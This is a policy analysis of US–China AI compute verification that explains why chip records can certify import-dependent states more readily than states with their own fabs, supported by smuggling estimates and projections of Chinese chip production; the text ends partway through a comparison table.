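# Domestic Chip Fabrication and Asymmetry in US–China Compute Verification

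## What compute verification is and what the asymmetry claim says

Compute verification is the practice of checking what a state does with AI by checking its hardware. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and it is usually counted in AI chips, the specialised processors in AI data centres. If two governments agreed to limit the size of the models that either may train, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and most proposals rely on the chips for that evidence. If a state buys all its AI chips, its suppliers will have records of the sales, but there may be no such records if it makes its own. This difference raises the question of whether a US–China agreement on compute could be equal.

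No such agreement exists. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two sides had also discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

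Limits on training exist only in researchers' drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the amount of computation in a training run and track AI chips to verify the cap. Under the milder model agreement in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, both states would declare any training run above a set size in advance, and a large run would break the rules only if its owner hid it or refused monitoring. Whether governments would sign such an agreement can depend on whether they can verify it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out. The tools for doing so are not ready, and the mechanisms that Shih, Song and colleagues describe in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

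### Why count chips, and what the count has to prove

A verifier could in principle track other things that training consumes, such as electricity, data or algorithms, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer chips for practical reasons. Electricity has many uses besides AI. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that an inspector could hardly account for every copy. AI chips are specialised and bulky, and frontier training needs many of them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), and developers have since moved to much larger clusters. Testing only the AI products that a country releases would miss any it keeps to itself.

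Counting chips does not cover small projects. A fixed limit on chips also becomes less restrictive every year, because improvements in hardware and algorithms let each chip do more.

When verification is based on chips, the verifier has two jobs. The first is to check that the declared chips do what their owner promised. If a laboratory reports that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for three months, the verifier can rerun a sample of that training on a cluster that both sides trust, and can compare the reported workload with power readings from the data centre. The second job is to check for undeclared compute, meaning chips that a party holds but has not reported. For this job, the verifier has no report to test. Certifying a country means stating, on evidence the other parties accept, that it holds no significant amount of undeclared compute.

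Baker and colleagues divide the work more finely, into four subgoals. Three concern clusters that the state has declared: whether its reports are true, whether the reported activity obeys the rules, and whether the same machines also did something unreported. The fourth concerns hidden clusters. Other papers make a similar division. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists mechanisms against covert projects separately from those for declared chips.

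A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of the two checks is easier to beat, so a verification regime is roughly as good as its weaker check, as Baker and colleagues argue. Suppose cameras and meters would catch 95 per cent of misuse in declared data centres, but only one hidden data centre in five would be found. A careful cheat would then use a hidden data centre and have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and better meters would not raise that chance.

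One way to find undeclared chips is to search for them using satellites and public sources. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses different chips as a number of H100s, a model from the American designer Nvidia). They also report that the research institute Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Owners are easier to trace than buildings, and Epoch AI matched 15.7 million chips to a company. Of the remainder, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown holders. A state trying to hide its chips could presumably hide them better than the holders in that last group.

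The alternative is to count chips where they are made and follow each one to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if this works, the verifier has to search only once, for chips that already exist when the agreement starts. The method requires someone trustworthy at the point of production, so how a chip is produced matters a good deal.

### How an AI chip is made

Engineers first design the circuits with specialised software. This stage produces only files, so there is nothing physical to count.

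A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch and deposit material, and the process repeats for each layer. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area, and the most advanced lithography machines draw them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The industry labels successive generations "7 nm", "3 nm" and so on, but Grunewald and Phenicie warn that these labels no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. A finished wafer carries many copies of the circuit, which the maker cuts into separate pieces called dies. Some dies do not work, and the share that do is called the yield. Knowing how many wafers went through a fab is therefore not enough for an outsider to work out how many usable dies came out.

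A processor die needs fast memory to be useful for AI. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies made in separate fabs. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base. The H100 combines one processor die with six stacks of HBM, or five in some versions. Packaging also has imperfect yield, so some good dies are lost at this step.

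The product people loosely call a chip is now a module about the size of a long hardcover book. Manufacturers put about four to eight modules in a server, along with an ordinary processor, networking parts and cooling, and customers mostly buy whole servers.

The United States leads in chip design, through Nvidia and Google among others, and China has its own designers, such as Huawei and Biren. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and Japan supplies other key equipment and materials. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost all advanced processor dies and dominates advanced packaging, which makes Taiwan the centre of both steps. Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Server assembly takes place in several countries, including the United States.

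China is trying to do all of this domestically. Its leading contract manufacturer, SMIC, reached volume production of 7 nm-class chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. US export controls contributed to this effort by barring Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at overseas fabs. As the Council on Foreign Relations observes, this forces all Chinese AI chip production into fabs inside China.

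### The claim in its strongest form

The idea grew out of general work on verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the 2025 paper's lead author, described three ways to produce AI chips in secret: under-report the output of a declared fab, run undeclared machines inside one, or build a secret fab. Wasil and colleagues then identified domestic manufacture as a way to avoid appearing in customs data, which record a chip only when it crosses a border. Both works treated secret production as a detection problem and proposed countermeasures, including fab inspections.

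This leads to the asymmetry claim, which is that a regime can certify import-dependent states but not fab-owning ones. An import-dependent state obtains all its AI chips from foreign makers, so companies outside its control hold records of every chip it adds. A verifier can compare those records with the state's declarations (this is chip accounting) and certify the state if the two agree. A fab-owning state, one with fabs on its territory that can make AI chips, keeps the only records of its own output. If its declarations match those records, that shows little more than consistency. Closer monitoring of its declared data centres does not help either, because a state that was cheating would put the extra chips somewhere else.

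America's best chips come mostly from a Taiwanese manufacturer and use largely Korean memory, so foreign companies hold records of them. China's own chips come from Chinese fabs. However a treaty is worded, the US total would therefore rest on evidence from third parties, while China's would rest on its own word. By this reasoning, a US–China agreement can never treat both sides alike.

The argument also gets stronger as China moves away from imports. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts that Washington has approved the sale of some advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Beijing has not let its domestic AI firms buy them. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may license, while China builds its own supply chain. But the shift is not complete. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist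 Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips.

Some of the asymmetry claim's premises are weaker than others. Buyers' records are also incomplete. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer with helping to send US-assembled Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026); he has pleaded not guilty. Chips that travel this way are counted in Nvidia's production figures but attributed to the wrong customer. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret. If they are right, the claim has to rest on known fabs whose output outsiders cannot count. Those fabs depend on foreign tools, whose sellers also keep records. China remains the largest market for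 chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### Three meanings of "asymmetric", and one of "inherent"

"Asymmetric" can refer to certification, to visibility or to value, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

How hard a state is to certify depends on whether it buys or makes its chips, not on which state it is. A Gulf state that imports every chip would be easy to certify, while China, which makes some of its own, would be hard. But if the United States can also make AI chips at home, it would be hard to certify too, and the asymmetry would be between the two great powers and all other states rather than between the United States and China.

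Unequal visibility refers to differences in what the United States and China can see of each other's production. Both have national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, which work without the other side's cooperation. The United States also has partners along the supply chain. South Korea and Japan were among the nine partners that joined it in a November 2026 declaration on securing AI supply chains, VOA reported. China has fewer such partners, though it can read what listed American and Taiwanese companies publish about their sales. It is not clear from this which side sees more, and a state could be hard to certify even if its rival's intelligence services had a fairly good idea of its output.

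Unequal value means that the same hidden stock is worth more to one side than to the other. If, for example, each side could conceal 200,000 H100-equivalents, and one declared ten million while the other declared one million, the concealed chips would add 2 per cent to the larger stock and 20 per cent to the smaller. The value of secrecy also depends on how much each government thinks a lead is worth. War on the Rocks considers the case in which a large enough lead brings a lasting advantage. A state that is behind may then welcome monitoring for the warning it gives, while the leader has little reason to take part. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Two states could be equally hard to certify and equally visible to each other and still disagree about whether the same remaining doubt was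 tolerable.

In this report, an inequality is inherent if it would remain under any access that the parties could plausibly grant. The current lack of inspections for this purpose at Chinese fabs does not make the gap inherent, because inspections could be introduced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and describe a regime that tracks every AI chip from fabrication onwards and halts production at any fab where tracking is impossible. They consider this technically sufficient. A maker that accepted it would be about as easy to certify as a buyer. But they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are most of what makes it hard to judge what access the parties could plausibly grant.

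Nuclear arms control gives some idea of how much access rival states will grant. Baker recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and admitted inspectors. International inspectors in Iraq had powers well beyond the usual ones, but this was because Iraq had lost a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept such terms. Access can also widen over time. Early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure since. But the stronger system applies mainly to states without nuclear weapons, so it is an imperfect guide to what the United States and China would allow in their most valuable factories.

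Rivals have found it hard to agree on even small amounts of access for inspectors. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks interprets both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, since neither followed from seismology. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that would have needed on-site inspections.

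## Why chip records can clear a buyer but not a maker

Chip accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse. Any AI chip in a country today was there when the counting began, or came out of a domestic fab, or arrived as an import, and nobody has since exported or scrapped it. Adding up those flows gives the number of chips the country should hold. Subtracting the number it has declared leaves the undeclared stock:

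undeclared stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements − declared stock

If the verifier knew all six figures exactly, the balance would equal the number of chips the state was hiding, which is zero for an honest state. In practice the verifier knows each figure only to within some error. The undetected margin is the largest undeclared stock a state could hold without contradicting the verifier's evidence. When the best estimates balance to zero, the margin is the sum of the six errors.

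A cautious verifier would add errors in full, so that errors of 3,000 and 4,000 chips combine to 7,000, because a state that is cheating may be able to push every figure in the direction that suits it. Statisticians usually let independent errors partly cancel, which is fair for honest mistakes and would give 5,000.

### Where the errors come from

The opening stock of chips is hard to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions of AI chips already exist, with no known central tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not match to a company, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

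Checking old sales could shrink that number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chip manufacturers and distributors to hand over their records for the previous few years, and international inspectors would check samples of them. The draft assumes that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels, which is plausible for chips that somebody sold. An error in the opening stock at least does not grow, and old chips lose value as better ones appear.

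For imports, the verifier can use sellers' accounts and customs data. Even outsiders can roughly estimate sales from published figures. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by taking the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, dividing it among chip models and applying estimated prices. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million processors from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the succeeding Blackwell generation. A verifier with the invoices should get a more accurate total, but that total would not show where the chips ended up.

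Exports and retirements reduce the expected stock, so a cheating state would overstate them. It could keep chips but report them as exported or scrapped. Baker considers the possibility that a state secretly removes chips from the facility that is supposed to destroy them. Exports are easier to check than scrapping because the receiving country should have a matching import record.

A state can also inflate its declared stock by showing inspectors equipment that does not work. US prosecutors allege a version of this in the Super Micro case, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw dummies and the real machines had already gone to China. If they are right, a verifier calculating a national balance would have wrongly subtracted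 those 2,107 servers.

Domestic production is zero for a state that imports all its chips, so it adds no error to the chip balance. For a state with its own fabs, it may be the largest figure in the balance, and the verifier has only the state's own records of it.

### Estimating a maker's output

A verifier who does not trust those records has to work from what goes into the chips. The estimate is:

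chips produced = packaging yield × the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The first bracket is the number of chips the maker has enough working processor dies to build, and the second is the number it has enough high-bandwidth memory to build. Each chip needs both, so the smaller number limits output, and the maker stores any surplus dies or memory. Some units then fail in packaging.

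Anyone who can buy a finished chip can open it, measure the dies and count the memory stacks. Die size largely determines how many dies fit on a wafer. Die yield is harder to find out because manufacturers keep it secret. A customer who knew a fab's yield could estimate what each working die cost to make and use that estimate to negotiate the price. A competitor could judge how well the fab's manufacturing process was working. A Chinese fab also has reason to hide its yield from the US government, which could use it to help judge whether export controls were working.

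A yield figure from an earlier date or a different chip is a poor substitute for current data on the same chip. Yield usually rises as engineers gain experience with a process, and larger dies tend to have lower yields because a single defect can ruin more silicon. Manufacturers can also switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a weaker model, so what counts as a working die depends partly on what they are prepared to sell.

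The formula also assumes that a maker builds this year's chips from this year's parts, which can be badly wrong. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes a "die bank" of processor dies from TSMC that kept production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips going through 2024 and 2025. A verifier who counted only wafers at Chinese fabs would have put Ascend output much too low. Each bracket therefore needs to include parts in storage as well as new ones. The input that limits production can also change. SemiAnalysis expected the die bank to run out, but it expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then that processor dies would no longer be the limit.

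### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an importer holds 400,000 chips and its suppliers' records are accurate to within 1 per cent. The verifier is then unsure about 4,000 chips.

A hypothetical maker processes 120,000 wafers a year, with 60 dies on each. Each chip uses two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and packaging yield is 80 per cent. The verifier knows only that die yield is between 30 and 50 per cent.

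| Processor dies | At 30% die yield | At 50% die yield |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dies on all wafers | 7,200,000 | 7,200,000 |
| Working dies | 2,160,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Pairs of working dies | 1,080,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Finished chips, if memory were unlimited | 864,000 | 1,440,000 |

On this evidence alone, the verifier could be wrong by more than half a million chips. But the maker also has only 4 million HBM stacks, enough for 500,000 packages, of which 400,000 will work. Even the worst die yield provides more than twice the dies that the maker can use, so memory limits the year's total. The verifier therefore does not need to know the die yield, which is the fab's most closely guarded number.

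Estimating the maker's output requires a good count of its memory stacks. If the true number could be 25 per cent higher than the estimate of 4 million, the maker may have 5 million stacks, enough for 500,000 chips instead of 400,000. That leaves 100,000 chips in doubt, 25 times the importer's margin of 4,000. The importer's margin also covers every chip it owns, while the maker's covers only one year of production.

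The errors also multiply. A supplier's record is a count of finished products, whereas the maker's total comes from a chain of estimates, and an error in any estimate used to set the upper limit carries through to the result. If packaging yield might be 90 per cent rather than 80, for example, the upper limit rises from 500,000 to 562,500.

The unused dies create a problem for later years. Packaging 500,000 chips takes a million dies, so the maker ends the year with between 1.16 million and 2.6 million to spare. If someone secretly supplied it with another million stacks of memory, it could make 100,000 more chips. If foreign companies make the memory, they will have records that allow the maker to be checked partly as a buyer would be. If the maker produces its own memory and expands production, die yield eventually matters again. Above 8.64 million stacks a year, the maker would run short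 of dies if its yield were 30 per cent. Above 14.4 million, it would run short even at 50 per cent, and the whole range in the table would be uncertain again.

How much undeclared chips matter depends on what the agreement limits. If both states had to cut their declared stocks from 400,000 chips to 40,000, the importer might actually have 44,000 in total, which is probably tolerable. The maker might have 140,000, three and a half times its limit.

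### How many chips go missing after the sale

The 1 per cent error for the importer is optimistic. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

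The estimate uses two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, covers chips leaving the legal supply chain. Resale evidence covers the market for banned chips inside China. A smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, so each kind of evidence should lead to roughly the same total.

Epoch AI lists diversion cases that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. The larger, the Super Micro case, accounts for about 141,000. Prosecutors say that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

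The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but that figure comes from a gap in an inventory rather than a traced shipment, and the model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having arrived.

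The model then allows for undetected smuggling, on which there is little evidence. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. Under these assumptions, the median estimate from the diversion evidence is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

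Epoch AI's model estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Much of this approach comes from CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers claimed implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gives a median of about 700,000 chips.

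Epoch AI combines the two estimates by running a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and averages the results, with more weight on the diversion estimate. It acknowledges that this averaging narrows the interval. The published range therefore looks more certain than it should, because the two estimates are supposed to measure the same quantity, some of the same chips may appear in both, and averaging them does not reduce the uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected.

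Other estimates are similar but not really independent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024. An older forecast, CNAS (2023), put the upper limit for 2025 at about 4 per cent of the world's AI chip production, under assumptions that favoured the smugglers.

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Researchers convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI assumes more of the newer, faster Blackwell chips than Zakaria does, so its total corresponds to only about 466,000 physical chips.

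### What smuggling means for a state that only imports

China's record is the best available test of how well sellers' records track chips that somebody wants to hide, although China also makes chips and has not promised to declare them. By Epoch AI's figures, China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production, and the smuggled chips would increase that total by more than half. If the importer in the example had hidden purchases in the same proportion, it would have about 220,000 undeclared chips, more than twice the maker's margin. Sellers' current records could not clear a buyer that might be hiding chips on this scale.

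Selling these chips inside China is legal, so dealers can advertise, and stopping the trade has been left mainly to the United States. An agreement to declare chips might make smuggling harder, because China could then be expected to police its own importers. But if China meant to cheat, it could protect them instead, and it would presumably stop them from advertising. Much of the resale evidence would then disappear.

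A smuggled chip is in its manufacturer's accounts, so a verifier who knows how many chips the manufacturers sold and checks what every customer still has will find a shortfall somewhere. This is how Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were discovered. If a state secretly makes a chip and the fab never reports it, there is no shortfall in anyone else's accounts.

A verifier cannot clear importers one at a time. Perfect records for the 20,000 chips a country declares would not rule out that it also received chips that disappeared from a company in a neighboring country. Until the verifier finds the missing chips or narrows down where they could have gone, any importer that smugglers can reach might be hiding them. Buyers are therefore easy to certify only if there is good accounting for all of them, including companies in countries that may not have joined the agreement.

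### What sellers' records would need to contain

An ordinary invoice lists the first customer, the product and the quantity. A record used for verification would also have to identify each chip's ultimate owner and physical location, and be updated when either changed. The American cases illustrate why.

A customer's address can be misleading. In November 2026, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia (recounted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). Shipping papers may be misleading too. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore and left with paperwork that looked valid. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with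 those of a nonexistent brand.

Export licences, by contrast, can overstate how many chips China has imported. US officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. But Beijing has been holding its companies back from buying, so many of those chips may never have arrived. A verifier who counted licensed chips as imports could accuse China of hiding chips it never received.

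To track where chips are, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a registry in which data centre operators list their chips and update the entry whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample. The paper rates the registry as highly feasible within a year, though adding existing chips would take much more work.

Inspectors also need to know that the chip they are checking is the one in the registry, and a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a recording from December 2025 shows people using a hair dryer to swap the stickers the evening before a US government inspection. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip would be harder to move to another chip. The H100 has such a key, but it is unclear how well it is protected against a capable state, and anyone who extracted it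 could make another chip pass for the original. Designing and testing better protection would probably take at least two years.

An Nvidia spokesman said in 2025 that the company's system already tracks all transactions in its processors, including second-hand sales of older ones (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The gap at Megaspeed gives some reason to doubt that tracking sales is enough.

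Governments have begun to demand more information about chips. Since November 2026, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have needed a US licence. Buyers with headquarters in the United States can be exempt, but exporters must report those sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their processor imports and power use. Disclosures like Malaysia's could be particularly useful to a verifier because they would come from the buyer's side, so a seller's mistake would not automatically carry over.

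The same US rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to house newly supplied US-controlled chips if it will give companies headquartered in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this rented compute, and so does any balance that counts only the chips inside a country's borders. An agreement would have to settle whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents all year belongs in Malaysia's declaration or China's.

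## How many AI chips China can make, and how closely outsiders can estimate it

Chinese customers received about two million AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them and Huawei 572,000, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The chip businesses of Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together supplied another 19 per cent.

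Chip shipments don't reliably show how many chips China can make by itself, because Huawei has built many of its chips from foreign parts. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's production describes a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. To estimate domestic output, outsiders have to work out how many of each part Chinese factories can now supply.

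### Processor dies

SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, on a 7 nm-class process called N+3. The process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. The extra exposures slow production and raise the risk of defects.

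In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, and it thought SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. At two dies per chip, that would take three million working dies.

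SMIC's yields are secret, but Epoch AI gives an example of how strongly they depend on die size. Suppose 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, a die of A square millimetres made on the same process would have a yield of 0.7^(A/137). The yield would be 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die, 18 per cent for the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's dies of about 400.

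This may explain why the 950 has less processing power than the chip it replaces. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends much more on SMIC. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also suspects production trouble, and says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. McGuire and SemiAnalysis wrote about three months apart.

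Part of the confusion comes from the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), described the number of these dies as low compared with SMIC's production. A year later, SemiAnalysis estimated the number at more than 2.9 million.

Outsiders are also unsure how many fabs to count. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of Huawei-linked fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis was citing reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, though the plants were still being built or equipped.

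Tool sellers' records are of limited help here because they show which building bought a machine, but not which building's wafers went through it. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. US sanctions covered the building that made advanced chips, while its neighbour could import tools for older processes.

### Memory, packaging and tools

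High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main limit on how many AI chips China can make, according to both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. China's requests in its 2025 trade talks with Washington are consistent with this. SemiAnalysis reports that China asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

China's main producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, which mostly makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that put CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory.

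Even that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. At four stacks per chip, 240,000 chips would need about a million stacks. Either China was making more HBM than Downing could see, the chips were late, or some of the memory came from elsewhere.

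Outsiders cannot work out from CXMT's revenue how many HBM stacks it makes. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The company attributed the increase to higher capacity and a faster start-up of its fabs, but also to higher DRAM prices during a shortage.

Huawei can also avoid HBM. Epoch AI believes the 950PR, the other version of Huawei's 2026 chip, uses something close to LPDDR, the slower memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. However, the Russian-language article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes the memory as Huawei's own HBM. If Epoch AI is right, half of the 1.5 million chips it expects from Huawei in 2026 do not use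 HBM, the part a verifier would find easiest to count. LPDDR has so many other uses that knowing CXMT's total output would not show how much went into AI chips.

Packaging is less of a constraint. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths. China can still import most of the machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies by their copper contacts and would let Huawei stack processor dies. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. EV Group, which makes a type that is even more important to Huawei's plans, is private and publishes no accounts. China is also developing its own machines, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

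Progress on lithography is slower. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacements for the banned machines until after 2030, which would leave SMIC at about 5 nm until then. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has acknowledged that China cannot use EUV machines and still relies on DUV, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei's answer is to stack processor dies, but its roadmap has no AI chips built this way before 2030.

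### The estimates side by side

McGuire writes that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis thought this was far too low and expected Huawei alone to ship 805,000. McGuire, however, attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's September forecast gives a similar range, but for 2026 and assuming Huawei would have only Chinese HBM.

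The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of America's. The Hudson Institute cites the same think tank's estimate for Huawei of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, a unit based on a newer Nvidia chip. McGuire assumed one million Huawei chips in his main scenario and two million in a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei.

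Comparing these figures requires a common unit. At 8-bit precision, an Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100. The 910C does not support 8-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where it is about 0.8 times as fast. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits. The Institute for Progress's report on chip exports counts B300-equivalents at 8 bits, and the conversion below assumes that the range cited by Hudson does too. If that assumption is wrong, the conversion could be far off, because a B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The table also counts a 910B as half a 910C.

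| Estimate | Year | As published | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 chips | 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipments | 2025 | 805,000 chips | 580,000 |
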